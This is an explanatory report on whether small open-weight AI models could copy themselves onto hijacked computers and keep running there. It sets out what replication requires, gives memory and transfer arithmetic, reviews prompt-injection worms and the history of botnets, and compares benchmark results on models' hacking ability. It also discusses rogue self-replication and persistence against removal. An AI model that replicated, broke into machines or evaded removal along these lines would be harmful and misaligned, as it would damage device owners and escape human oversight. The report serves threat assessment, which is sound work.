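# Could small open-weight AI models keep themselves running on hijacked computers?

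## What would a model need in order to live on hijacked computers?

Autonomous replication is the ability of an AI system to set up working copies of itself on other computers and keep them running without human direction. The largest commercial models run in data centres that their developers control, so copying one elsewhere would require stealing it first. But anyone can download the parameters (the numbers that make up a trained model) of open-weight models, such as Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, and run them on their own hardware. After release, the developer cannot monitor a model's use or take it back. According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised in IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*, misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace than misuse of other models.

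*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026) reports experiments at the AI company Anthropic. Zhou and Freeman think small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves across cheap household devices such as smart ovens and off-brand television boxes. Whether they are right depends on several abilities the models would need and on the devices' hardware.

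### What it takes to run a model

Downloaded weights are a large file that does nothing by itself. To get output from them, a computer loads them into memory, then does arithmetic with them for every token it produces, a token being about three quarters of an English word. This process is called inference.

The memory needed depends mostly on how many parameters the model has and how many bits the computer spends on each. Take a model with 27 billion parameters (27B). At 16 bits apiece, which is two bytes, the parameters fill 54 gigabytes. Google adds 20% for overhead when it estimates memory for its Gemma models, and the same allowance here gives 64.8 GB. Round each parameter to 4 bits and the total falls to a quarter of that, 16.2 GB. Both totals match the ones in UVA Research Computing's *Gemma 3 Memory Requirements*, a University of Virginia guide that covers Google's 27B model. As a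 rule of thumb:

memory in GB ≈ parameters in billions × (bits per parameter ÷ 8) × 1.2

So the model needs a data-centre graphics processor in its original form, but only a good gaming card once its weights are rounded. This rounding, called quantization, lowers quality somewhat. Google also publishes versions that it trained with the rounding simulated, which recovers most of the loss.

That sum leaves out the memory needed for the text the model is working on. For the 4-bit 27B model, UVA Research Computing put this at 1.4 GB for 4,000 tokens and 11.2 GB for 32,000, which brings the total to 27.4 GB. The 32,000-token figure is more realistic here because a program that works for hours accumulates a lot of text.

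Models with names such as 26B-A4B or 122B-A10B are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters (4 or 10 billion in these cases) for each token. This makes them faster, but all their parameters still have to fit in memory. Google's 26B-A4B needs 14.4 GB at 4 bits, not much less than the 17.5 GB its ordinary 31B model needs. By the standards of 2026, models of up to about 35 billion parameters are small, those of up to about 150 billion are mid-sized, and the rest are large. Google's smallest Gemma 4 model fits into 2.9 GB at 4 bits, and a version for phones fits into 1.1 GB.

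A model can run only if the computer has enough memory, and the processor determines its speed. Graphics processors suit the work because they do thousands of multiplications at once, but an ordinary processor can also run a small, heavily rounded model more slowly. Disk space and connection speed matter too, because model files are far larger than an old-fashioned worm, which can be smaller than a photograph. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at the research group Palisade used a version of the mid-sized Qwen3.5-122B-A10B that takes up about 119 GB, and ran it on two data-centre processors with 80 GB of memory each. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, a file of that size takes more than two and a half hours to arrive, while the 27B model at 4 bits takes about 18 minutes.

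### From a model to an agent

A model turns text into more text. To act on a computer, it needs a harness, which is ordinary software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The model and harness together are called an agent. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes agents in which the harness sends the model a goal and a list of possible actions. The model writes some reasoning and then an action, such as a command to run. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model for the next step.

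The model's only record of the job is the text in a growing prompt. When that text became too long, the simplest harness in the 2023 tests dropped the oldest actions. A long job can therefore fail even if the model could do each part separately.

Copying an agent means copying its weights, its harness and the prompt that starts it. The weights account for nearly all of the data.

### Five requirements, and what would count as evidence

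The term "autonomous replication and adaptation" (ARA) comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, formerly ARC Evals. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) dates METR's proposal to July 2023. Kinniment and colleagues gave the full definition that December: a system has this ability to the extent that it can make money, buy computing power, install and improve itself on new systems, and try another approach when one fails. The agents they tested, which ran on GPT-4 and an early version of Claude, completed only the easiest of twelve tasks.

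METR deliberately left escape from a developer out of the definition, since somebody might steal or leak the weights. An open-weight model requires no theft or leak. Hijacking removes another requirement, because a program that takes over computers does not have to earn money to rent them. Open weights and hijacking also reduce the requirements in *RepliBench*, a set of tests from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) that divides replication into obtaining weights, obtaining resources, getting onto new computers and persisting there. An open model can download its weights and obtain resources by breaking into computers.

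The program has to find a machine it can reach, gain access to it, get a model running there, repeat these steps from the new machine, and survive attempts at removal.

A model would need to find a computer that it can reach over a network, that has a flaw it can exploit, and that has enough memory to run it. A convincing test of this ability would give the model no address and include mostly unsuitable machines. Air and colleagues had models break into servers and install copies there, but they named the target in the prompt. They suspect that finding reachable, exploitable servers with graphics processors is the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.

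**Gaining access** means running commands on someone else's computer without permission, usually by exploiting a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an outsider in. If testers plant one easy flaw on an undefended machine and the model gets in, that shows it can carry out that kind of break-in, but it is a poor guide to how often the model would get into maintained computers. The Palisade targets had no web application firewall or intrusion detection, and each kept login details where an intruder could find them. Better evidence would be a success rate across many machines running ordinary software in its usual state, with defences switched on.

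**Getting a model running.** The test is whether the new copy answers a question. Moving the files is a weaker result. When Air and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 install an open model on a machine it had broken into, the weights arrived in 32 of 37 attempts, but the copy answered in only 6. Even producing a working copy may be far from the full ability to self-replicate. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses an earlier experiment in which a system copied its weights and harness to another filesystem and worked around errors on the way. According to the post, this did not technically meet METR's threshold.

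**Repeated copying.** To keep spreading, a model needs its copies to make further working copies. A test of this has to show the copies replicating without human help, preferably over several generations, because each copy may be set up a little worse than the one before. The average number of working copies that one copy produces before someone removes it is called the reproduction number, a term from epidemiology. The population grows if this number stays above one and dies out if it stays below one. If a copy tries *n* machines in its lifetime and succeeds on each with probability *p*, its reproduction number is *n* × *p*. A copy that fails nine times out of ten can therefore still spread if it tries more than ten machines, while one that succeeds half the time will die out if defenders remove it after a single attempt. A laboratory success rate, whether low or high, is weak evidence of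 whether a model would spread until somebody measures how many attempts a copy gets.

Tests of single steps also can't establish *p*. If a model gets each of four steps right 80% of the time, and the errors are independent, it completes all four in only 41% of attempts. Zhou and Freeman found that models of 30B and under can do many of the steps but make mistakes when they have to do them in sequence. AISI therefore concludes that a model that fails its component tests very likely can't do the whole task, but doesn't assume that a model that passes them all can.

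**Surviving removal.** A single copy has to come back after a restart. One of METR's twelve tasks in 2023 was to write a script that starts the agent again whenever the machine reboots. The copy also has to survive software updates and an owner who notices that the computer has become slow. A population can survive the loss of individual copies, provided that new ones appear faster than defenders remove old ones. AISI asks whether an agent can keep its access and avoid coming back under human control "for extended periods". Evidence of that requires running the agent for days or weeks while people try to remove it, so an experiment that stops once the copy has answered its first question cannot provide it.

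### Three things that go by the name of "AI worm"

A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without a user's help. Headlines now call several kinds of program "AI worms", though they have little in common. TechRadar's *Researchers create AI "worms" able to spread between systems* is about pieces of text. Mogensen (2026), in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, describes software that runs its own language model. The practical difference is where the model runs, which determines who can turn it off.

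Some worms could rely on a commercial AI service. The worm itself would be a conventional program that sends a request over the internet to a company's model whenever it needs to work out its next step. This keeps the worm small and gives it access to the strongest models. However, the company can block the accounts in use, and every copy that depended on them can then do only what its fixed code allows.

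Other "AI worms" consist only of instructions that pass between AI assistants. *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) describes a prompt, named Morris-II after the 1988 internet worm, that made an AI email assistant reproduce it in its output. The prompt spread to other assistants this way and extracted confidential data. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), first published as *ClawWorm*, describes a similar attack, run on a closed test network, against agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source platform with more than 40,000 active installations. A single message could start the infection, which survived restarts and spread to other agents. The attack succeeded in 63% of trials and did not require access to any model's weights. In a related idea, called "personality self-replicators", an agent copies the few text files that define its character and aims, perhaps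 50 kilobytes in all, to another server and starts a new instance there. All of these need a model that somebody else is already running. Defenders can target the messages, the assistant software or the model provider. Cohen and colleagues built a filter that caught every copy of their prompt in testing, with false alarms in 1.5% of cases.

Of these programs, only one that carries its own model could live on hijacked computers in the full sense. Zhou and Freeman describe the weights as becoming part of the malware's payload. The program either brings the weights along or downloads them again from a public library of models, then runs inference on the machine it has taken over. If it brings them along, it needs no outside supplier once the transfer is complete, so no company can cut it off. But the model is bulky, so few machines can hold it and each transfer takes time, which reduces *n*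 in the sum above.

The main reason to accept that drawback, according to *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), is that a worm containing a language model could examine each machine, devise an attack for it and revise the attack when it fails. A conventional worm has a fixed set of break-in methods and stops working on machines that differ from what its author expected. The paper presents a working prototype confined to a virtual network.

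News reports can blur which model's weights were copied. In the Palisade experiments, only Qwen models reproduced themselves. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) described the experiments as showing AI models that "copy themselves", and listed GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 among the models tested. Those two models have no access to their own weights, so their task was to install a copy of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Claude Opus 4 got a copy working in 2 of 36 attempts, and GPT-5 never did.

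### Who starts it

Air and colleagues separate capability, whether a model can replicate when it tries, from propensity, whether it would try. Their experiments measured capability, since the prompt told the model to break in and copy itself. Kinniment and colleagues had also measured capability. When their agents refused a task, a human overseer rewrote the refusal as agreement and let the run continue.

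If a criminal or a state launches such a program on purpose, the model only needs to be capable enough. Its safety training is a small hindrance, since whoever holds the weights can remove it with some further training. A model that starts spreading on its own, which METR has since described as "rogue replication", must also be inclined to do so, and a closed model would also have to get its weights out of its developer's data centre. Once running, the program has much the same needs in both cases, including enough memory, flaws to exploit in other people's machines, and luck in evading defenders.

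## How did earlier worms and botnets survive, and what ended them?

Self-copying programs have run on other people's computers since at least 1988. The ones described here contained no language model. Some were worms, and others formed botnets, which are sets of hijacked machines that work together, usually under a human operator. Operators often use botnets for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which thousands of machines send a website so much traffic that it stops working.

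| Program | Active | Peak size (estimates) | Way in | Human upkeep | What reduced or ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | a few days in 1988 | 6,000 | flaws in Unix programs, weak passwords | none | disconnection, patches |
| Conficker | 2008 to at least 2019 | 9–15 million | Windows flaw | heavy for some months, then none | patches, blocked control addresses |
| Mirai | since 2016 | 600,000 | factory passwords | heavy, by rival operators | patches, internet providers, restarts |
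| WannaCry | May 2017, with stragglers for years | 200,000–300,000 | Windows flaw | none during the outbreak | an off switch, patches |
| Smominru (mining) | 2017 to at least 2019 | 526,000 | Windows flaw, weak passwords | regular | patches, clean-up by owners |
| Kimwolf | from August 2025; servers seized March 2026 | 2 million | unprotected home devices | constant | a fix at a proxy company, server seizures, an arrest |

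### Worms that nobody steered

Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released his worm on 2 November 1988. It reached perhaps 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet. Each new copy checked whether the machine already had one, but one time in seven it stayed regardless, because Morris expected administrators to fake a "yes" to keep the worm out. This happened so often that copies piled up until machines became too slow to use, and administrators noticed almost at once. Morris had built no way to recall or correct the worm. Administrators unplugged computers, and programmers at several universities sent out fixes within a day or so.

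WannaCry, which encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom, also had a mistake that nobody could fix after its release. It spread in May 2017 through a flaw in Windows file sharing. Each copy first tried to contact a specific web address and shut down if it got an answer. The address did not exist until Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered it within hours of the outbreak, not knowing what it would do. Most new copies then shut down. Microsoft had patched the flaw two months earlier, but many networks had not installed the patch, and copies kept turning up on them. In August 2018 a variant halted production at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

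Conficker lasted much longer. It appeared in November 2008, about a month after Microsoft had patched the Windows flaw it used, and still reached millions of machines. Its operators issued several new versions over the following months. Infected machines checked for instructions at web addresses that changed daily, and a coalition of companies and internet registries blocked most of those addresses in advance. The operators became inactive in 2009, but a decade later the worm was still on several hundred thousand machines whose owners had never patched or replaced them.

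Conficker survived for ten years with a fixed way of breaking in and nobody maintaining it, though it lost more than nine-tenths of its machines as owners patched old computers or threw them out. A program can survive this way without intelligence if there is a large supply of neglected machines, but it needs new ways of breaking in to keep growing.

### Mirai and the people who kept changing it

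Mirai infected security cameras, video recorders and home routers. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) reconstructs the botnet's first seven months. Much of the evidence came from monitoring a block of 4.7 million internet addresses for Mirai's attempts to find new victims.

The Mirai outbreak began on 1 August 2016 from a single address. It had infected 11,000 devices within ten minutes and 64,500 within 20 hours. At first it doubled about every 75 minutes, much slower than Blaster, an earlier Windows worm that doubled every nine minutes. The number of infected devices settled at 200,000 to 300,000, jumped to 600,000 in late November and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017.

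The original version got in by trying factory-default usernames and passwords from a list of 62 pairs. It was less self-sufficient than a true worm because an infected camera searched for further victims but only reported them to a server. A separate program run by the operator then infected them.

Restarting a device removed Mirai, but the factory password remained, so the device could soon be infected again. Patches worked better. The November peak came from a variant that used a flaw in home routers, and it faded after the German provider Deutsche Telekom patched its customers' routers. A few other internet providers may have caused the longer decline. On Telefónica Colombia's network, the number of infected devices fell by 98.5% between September and February, which Antonakakis and colleagues took as a sign that the company had stepped in. Ten networks held 44% of all infections in September,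 so a few companies could make a large difference.

Different versions of Mirai also competed with each other for devices. Its source code appeared on a public forum at the end of September 2016, and other people began running their own versions. The study identified 33 groups of control servers that had no infrastructure in common. When a copy entered a device, it shut down any rival malware it found, including other variants of Mirai.

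Mirai has lasted ten years because people kept replacing the parts that stopped working. *'Satori' IoT Botnet Operator Pleads Guilty* (Krebs, 2019) uses a plea agreement to trace the history of Satori, a botnet built from the leaked Mirai code. Through 2017 and into 2018, Satori's operators kept finding flaws in more kinds of device and adding ways to exploit them to the program. They renamed it with almost every improvement, and the successive versions infected up to 700,000 devices. Mirai code was still in use after Satori. In the third quarter of 2026, traffic classed as Mirai made up 46.5% of the data that Cloudflare (2026), a company that shields websites from DDoS attacks, blocked at the network level.

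### Kimwolf

Zhou and Freeman's forecast concerns cheap household electronics, and Kimwolf shows how many such devices one botnet can take over. Krebs on Security (2026) reported in January that about two-thirds of Kimwolf's devices were unofficial Android TV boxes with no built-in security. The boxes sell for $40 to $400 under many brand names, and some arrive with malware already installed. Kimwolf also targeted digital photo frames. It reached these devices through residential proxy networks, which rent out home internet connections, often without the household's meaningful consent.

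Kimwolf grew out of an older botnet, Aisuru, in August 2025. By mid-October it had about 800,000 devices, according to Security Affairs' *Lumen disrupts AISURU and Kimwolf botnet by blocking over 550 C2 servers*, and by January the security firm Synthient was tracking more than two million. Other counts are lower. The Chinese firm XLab estimated at least 1.8 million devices. It had seen 2.7 million internet addresses, but home devices change address over time and are not all switched on at once. Alaska Native News reported that US authorities have cited over a million devices.

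When Lumen, a large network operator, began blocking Kimwolf's control servers in October 2025, the botnet's operators restored service within hours. Lumen later blocked more than 550 servers belonging to Kimwolf and Aisuru, according to CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet's swift rise to 2M infected devices agitates security researchers*. After one takedown, Synthient's founder saw Kimwolf grow from almost nothing back to two million devices in a couple of days. Two takedowns in December led the operators to redesign its control system, and Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found the new version in February 2026.

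Synthient had meanwhile traced Kimwolf's rapid growth to a weakness in the proxy networks and warned 11 providers. The largest, IPIDEA, appears to have fixed it. Krebs on Security (2026) reported in March that this had slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but several other botnets had by then copied its way of spreading. On 19 March, US authorities seized the control infrastructure of four botnets, Kimwolf, Aisuru, JackSkid and Mossad, while Canadian and German police acted against suspected operators. Together the four had hijacked over three million devices, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). In May, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old from Ottawa on suspicion of building and running Kimwolf (Krebs on Security, 2026).

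The seizure's effect is hard to judge. Cloudflare (2026) blocked 805 attacks above one terabit per second between April and June, more than six times as many as in the first three months of the year, and then 251 between July and September. Cloudflare suggests that the police action may explain the fall, but this is doubtful because attacks rose after the seizure before they fell, and attackers have other ways of producing large attacks.

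New botnets have replaced the earlier ones. Dysphoria had more than 200,000 devices when Chinese researchers described it in XLab's *Botnet Rising Star*, and about 296,000 in August 2026, according to Shadowserver's *CRITICAL: Dysphoria Botnet Special Report* (2026). It is partly descended from JackSkid, one of the four botnets targeted in the March operation. Popa had at least two million devices when the FBI seized hundreds of web domains tied to it in July, according to Krebs's *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet* (2026).

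A takedown can help another botnet grow, because its operators can hijack the same insecure devices if they remain in people's homes. A Lumen engineer told CyberScoop that Aisuru and Kimwolf reached full strength only after police seized a rival, Rapper Bot, in August 2025.

### Control servers and operators

Police and security companies usually attack a botnet through its control servers. The operator can't use hijacked machines that receive no orders, and a few hundred servers are much easier to deal with than two million television boxes. Sality, a botnet that dated from 2003, had no central server to seize because its machines passed instructions to one another. Kapko (2026) reported in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* that Sality infected more than 11 million devices over 23 years.

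The security company CrowdStrike shut down Sality on 31 August 2026. Each infected machine kept a list of others to talk to, and CrowdStrike used those lists to trick the network into cutting its machines off for good. By then Sality had shrunk to little more than 15,000 machines, according to TechRadar's *A botnet running for 23 years* (2026). It had been very hard to remove because it had no central point of control, but defenders could attack it through the channel its machines used to communicate.

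A program with its own model could operate without outside orders. Seizing a control server or arresting the program's author would then do little to stop the copies already running, just as an arrest could not have stopped the Morris worm. But the program would have to carry the model's weights with it, because it could lose access to a public library of models.

An autonomous model would also have nobody to maintain it. Kimwolf's operators found a supply of devices that other botnets had not reached, replaced blocked servers within hours and redesigned the control system after it failed. Satori's operators kept adding new flaws to exploit as the old ones became less useful. A model would have to do this work itself, well enough to keep pace with the professionals who patch, block and investigate. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* gives reason to think a model could do one part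 of it, working out a new attack for each machine.

A model might find it harder to correct its own mistakes. A human operator who discovers a bad setting can send every machine an update. A model that noticed one, such as the Morris worm's one-in-seven reinfection rate, could change its own copy but would need a channel to reach the others. Sality had such a channel, and CrowdStrike used it against the botnet. Without one, each copy would have to discover the mistake itself.

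### Stolen processing power

Most of these botnets used the hijacked computers' internet connections to send junk traffic or relay other people's traffic, which takes little processing power. Cryptocurrency mining is a closer precedent for running a model, because a miner keeps the processor calculating constantly to earn small amounts of digital money.

Smominru did this on Windows machines, many of them servers, and got in partly through the flaw that WannaCry had used. The security company Proofpoint counted more than 526,000 infected machines in early 2018 and estimated that the botnet had earned up to $3.6 million. Proofpoint and its partners tried to cut the botnet off from its controls, but the operators recovered. Another company, Guardicore, found that Smominru infected about 90,000 machines in August 2019. A quarter of the victims were infected more than once because they had removed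 the malware without fixing the weakness that let it in. Smominru also removed rival miners from the machines it infected.

Thieves of computing power sometimes target institutions rather than collecting neglected machines in bulk. Kapko (2026), in *Officials extradite Canadian man to US for alleged cryptomining spree*, reported that US authorities accuse two men of breaking into universities' computers and using their processors to mine cryptocurrency. Universities often own research machines far more powerful than a television box, which would make those machines more useful to a program that carried a model.

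Smominru shows that criminals can put hundreds of thousands of hijacked processors to heavy work, and that owners often fail to keep the criminals out. But cryptocurrency mining divides into tiny, independent jobs, so even an old server with little memory can earn some money. A model cannot use spare capacity this way because all its parameters have to be in memory at once. On a slow processor, it may also take too long over each step to be useful for breaking into other computers.

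Kimwolf's recovery within a couple of days is a poor guide to how fast a population of models could recover, because a model is a much larger file. Unit 42's copy of Kimwolf is about 1.7 megabytes, while the weights of a 27B model at 4 bits are 13.5 gigabytes, nearly 8,000 times as much. Over a 100-megabit connection, Kimwolf arrives in about a seventh of a second and the model in 18 minutes. Putting Kimwolf on two million devices means moving 3.4 terabytes. Doing the same with the model would take 27,000 terabytes, assuming every device had room for it.

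Large infection counts also don't mean large amounts of computing power. Most devices in the Mirai study sent probes at under 250 bytes per second. This understates their capacity, since they sometimes paused for other tasks, but Antonakakis and colleagues took the low rate as a hint that the devices had weak processors, slow connections or both. Such hardware can run malware of one or two megabytes, but even a small model needs far more memory than many cameras and routers have.

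Heavy use of a machine can also give an intruder away. The Morris worm failed so quickly largely because it made computers unusable. A model that kept a processor busy for hours would risk being noticed on a laptop or office computer, but it might go unnoticed for much longer on a server that nobody checks.

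## How well can open models break into unfamiliar machines?

A worm built around a language model would have to work out how to break into each machine. Several groups tested open models' ability to do this in 2026, and the strongest can now sometimes complete long attacks without help. But those models are too large to run on nearly all the computers that botnets have hijacked. Models that fit on one graphics processor do worse, and researchers disagree about how much good supporting software could help them.

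### What the tests measure

Capture-the-flag puzzles come from hacking contests. The organiser hides a short piece of text, the flag, inside a program or on a computer, and the model has to retrieve it. The puzzles test separate skills, such as breaking weak encryption or working out what a program does without its source code. They are easy to score, but their designers made sure each one has a solution, and a model can read one hidden file without controlling the machine. CTF-Archive is a set of 285 difficult puzzles from CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

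Other tests measure whether a model can find or reproduce known flaws in real software. The Chinese company Z.ai reported that its GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on one such test, CyberGym, ahead of leading American models, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai had trained the model on practice tasks in finding vulnerabilities. Because the flaws in these tests are public, a model's training data may include descriptions of them. Finding a flaw is also only the first part of a break-in.

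ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, starts after a flaw has been found. It gives the model a flawed version of V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, along with the patch that fixes the flaw. The model must build the most powerful exploit it can. For each of 41 flaws, it earns credit for up to 16 milestones, from reaching the flawed code to running any code it chooses. The scores are a weak guide to attacks on neglected devices, since a camera that still has its factory password can be broken into without an exploit.

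Researchers use simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether a model can keep a long attack going. One range, "The Last Ones", was built for Britain's AI Security Institute. It has about 20 hosts and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete. The model starts with access to the network, which nobody defends, and setting off an alarm has no consequences.

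### The largest open models

Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which has 750 billion parameters, in June 2026. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged it probably the best open-weight model at hacking at the time. A month later Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token. The British and American institutes jointly tested K3 before its weights became public.

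| Test | GLM-5.2 (750B) | Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive, puzzles solved | 39.3% | not tested | 70.5% (GPT-5.5) |
| ExploitBench, milestones reached | 21.4% | 32% | 57.2% (Mythos Preview) |
| The Last Ones, average steps out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The joint UK AISI / CAISI (2026) assessment gives GLM-5.2 a slightly higher ExploitBench score of 24%. The testers switched off the closed models' outer safeguards against hacking requests, so the table mostly compares ability.

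Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. UK AISI / CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. A month earlier, Risky Biz had judged in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models could help experts but could not run fully automated campaigns. On ExploitBench, however, Kimi K3 did not exploit any of the 41 flaws to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome. The strongest closed models did so with 20 flaws on average.

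Several groups have estimated how many months open models trail closed ones in hacking ability. CAISI put GLM-5.2 close to Claude Opus 4.6, which is four months older. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports the same result on 70 short tasks. But on The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. Open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months. Lyptus Research estimated a lag of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

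A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview ten weeks before GLM-5.2 came out, yet Mythos Preview's ExploitBench score was more than two and a half times GLM-5.2's. UK AISI warned that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat that jump. In August, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* reported that open models had not yet reached Mythos Preview's level.

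Long attacks remain the main weakness of open models. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was technically strong on short tasks but completed none of the company's multi-stage scenarios. The model often finished the early stages but failed to build on them to complete the rest. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reported that Kimi K3 was the first open model to complete one of these scenarios. Neither model succeeded in Irregular's tests of open-ended research on real software. A program running alone would have no human attacker to step in when the model gets stuck.

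Refusals are unlikely to prevent open models from breaking into machines. The safety non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it was given and was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in ability, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. CAISI found that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but none of ten exploit-building tasks that didn't state a malicious purpose.

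Model size is a much bigger obstacle for a program that has to run on hijacked machines. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at 8 bits per parameter. By the rule of thumb given earlier, that takes about 900 GB of memory, or twelve data-centre processors with 80 GB each. Kimi K3 would need 1,680 GB even at 4 bits, or 21 of those processors. A criminal could rent that hardware, but a program spreading through ordinary servers and household devices would almost never find it.

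### Smaller models against 300 servers

*The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of models by size. A group led by Fudan University in Shanghai tested 19 open and closed models on 300 servers. Each server ran one program with a known flaw, alongside either one or three programs without known flaws. The researchers used 30 flaws, published between 2015 and 2025, and built ten servers around each. They gave the model the server's address and some standard security tools, but no hint about which program was vulnerable. To succeed, the model had to gain the ability to run commands on the server within around 40 minutes or 40 steps.

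Success rates ranged from 10.7% to 69.3%. The table shows five of the open models and the best closed one.

| Model | Parameters | Released | Success with one other program | Success with three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (closed) | undisclosed | November 2025 | 69.3% | 68.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 trillion | November 2025 | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 235B | July 2025 | 21.3% | 25.3% |
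| Qwen2.5-72B | 72B | September 2024 | 12.0% | 10.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70B | December 2024 | 16.0% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32B | April 2025 | 29.3% | 17.3% |

Qwen3-32B is the only small model here, and it would fit on a good gaming graphics card with its weights rounded to 4 bits. It got into 70 of the 300 servers, as many as Qwen3-235B, which is seven times its size. It also beat two older models with more than twice its parameters. Age therefore seems to matter at least as much as size. Luo and colleagues found that success closely tracked a model's score on a general test of ability. In the replication tests by Air and colleagues, Qwen3.6-27B, a newer small model, likewise did better than the much larger but older Qwen3.5-122B-A10B.

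Extra programs on the server made little difference to most models, but Qwen3-32B fell from 44 successes in 150 to 26 when it had to pick the vulnerable program out of four instead of two. This suggests that a small model could struggle on the internet, where most of the software it finds will have no flaw it can use.

The study counted a server as compromised if the model succeeded in any of three tries. Qwen3-32B's overall result of 23% therefore means that between about 8% and 23% of its tries succeeded, depending on how often it repeated a success on the same server.

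A second study, *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), ran four models 100 times each against the same deliberately insecure machine. The smallest was Qwen2.5-Coder with 14 billion parameters, and the others were inexpensive or mid-range closed models. The Qwen model broke into the database in 44% of runs, compared with 69% to 92% for the others, but it read the stored login details in 60% of runs, more often than any other model. A small model that succeeds once may well fail the next time, even against an unchanged target.

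Agents also misjudge their own results. *From Assistant to Agent* (2026) examined 360 runs of AI hacking systems in which the systems reported 132 successes. When the researchers checked the records by hand, they could confirm only 69. A human operator can check whether a break-in worked, but a program on its own might try to install itself on a machine it had never entered, or stop trying on one where another attempt would have worked.

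### Can a harness make up for a small model?

Early results suggested that open models were harmless. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a study by Kang and colleagues in which an agent running on GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of known flaws, while the open models exploited none. Later evaluations, including RepliBench, also rated small models too weak to be a serious threat.

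*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by a group based mainly at the University of Toronto, disputes that conclusion. The group argues that earlier tests mistook a lack of knowledge for a lack of reasoning ability. A small model may correctly infer that a server has a certain kind of flaw but not remember the technical details needed to use it. They say a harness can supply those details when the model needs them.

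The group's agent identified the planted flaw in 82% of attempts and gained administrator control in 44%. The strongest evidence comes from three machines with flaws published in 2026, after the model's training had ended, so its knowledge of those flaws must have come from outside its weights. The harness gave the model public information about the flaws, and the agent took full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

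But the harness could not always get the model to write a working exploit. In two-thirds of the unsuccessful exploitation attempts, the agent found the right flaw and chose a suitable technique, but then produced faulty code or commands. The Toronto group attributes this to the limits of a relatively small model.

The model may not have been small by this report's standard, either. The paper doesn't name the model but says it fits on one processor with 80 GB of memory, which is enough for about 130 billion parameters at 4 bits each. The result therefore can't show that a 27B or 32B model would do as well, let alone one small enough for a television box.

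The security company AISLE ran a related test on finding flaws in source code, using old flaws that Anthropic said its Mythos Preview model had found when it announced the model in April 2026. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave the relevant pieces of code to smaller, cheaper models. All eight found a serious flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including GPT-OSS-20b, which has 20 billion parameters and uses 3.6 billion for each token. Only the mid-sized GPT-OSS-120b fully worked out a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, a related system. Qwen3 32B assessed the FreeBSD flaw well but wrongly reported that the OpenBSD code was sound.

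Fort calls this uneven pattern a "jagged frontier" and argues that the surrounding system matters more than the model. AISLE sells such a system, so it has an interest in that conclusion, although it has found many real flaws in widely used software. Larger models are uneven too. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes a separate test by the company Vidoc, where Claude Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three attempts and GPT-5.4 missed it every time.

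The FreeBSD result is weaker evidence that the models can find flaws than it looks, because some of them also reported a flaw once the code had been fixed. After a reader's challenge, Fort gave six of the models the corrected version, three times each. GPT-OSS-20b reported a flaw every time, as did the far larger Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right in all its runs on both versions.

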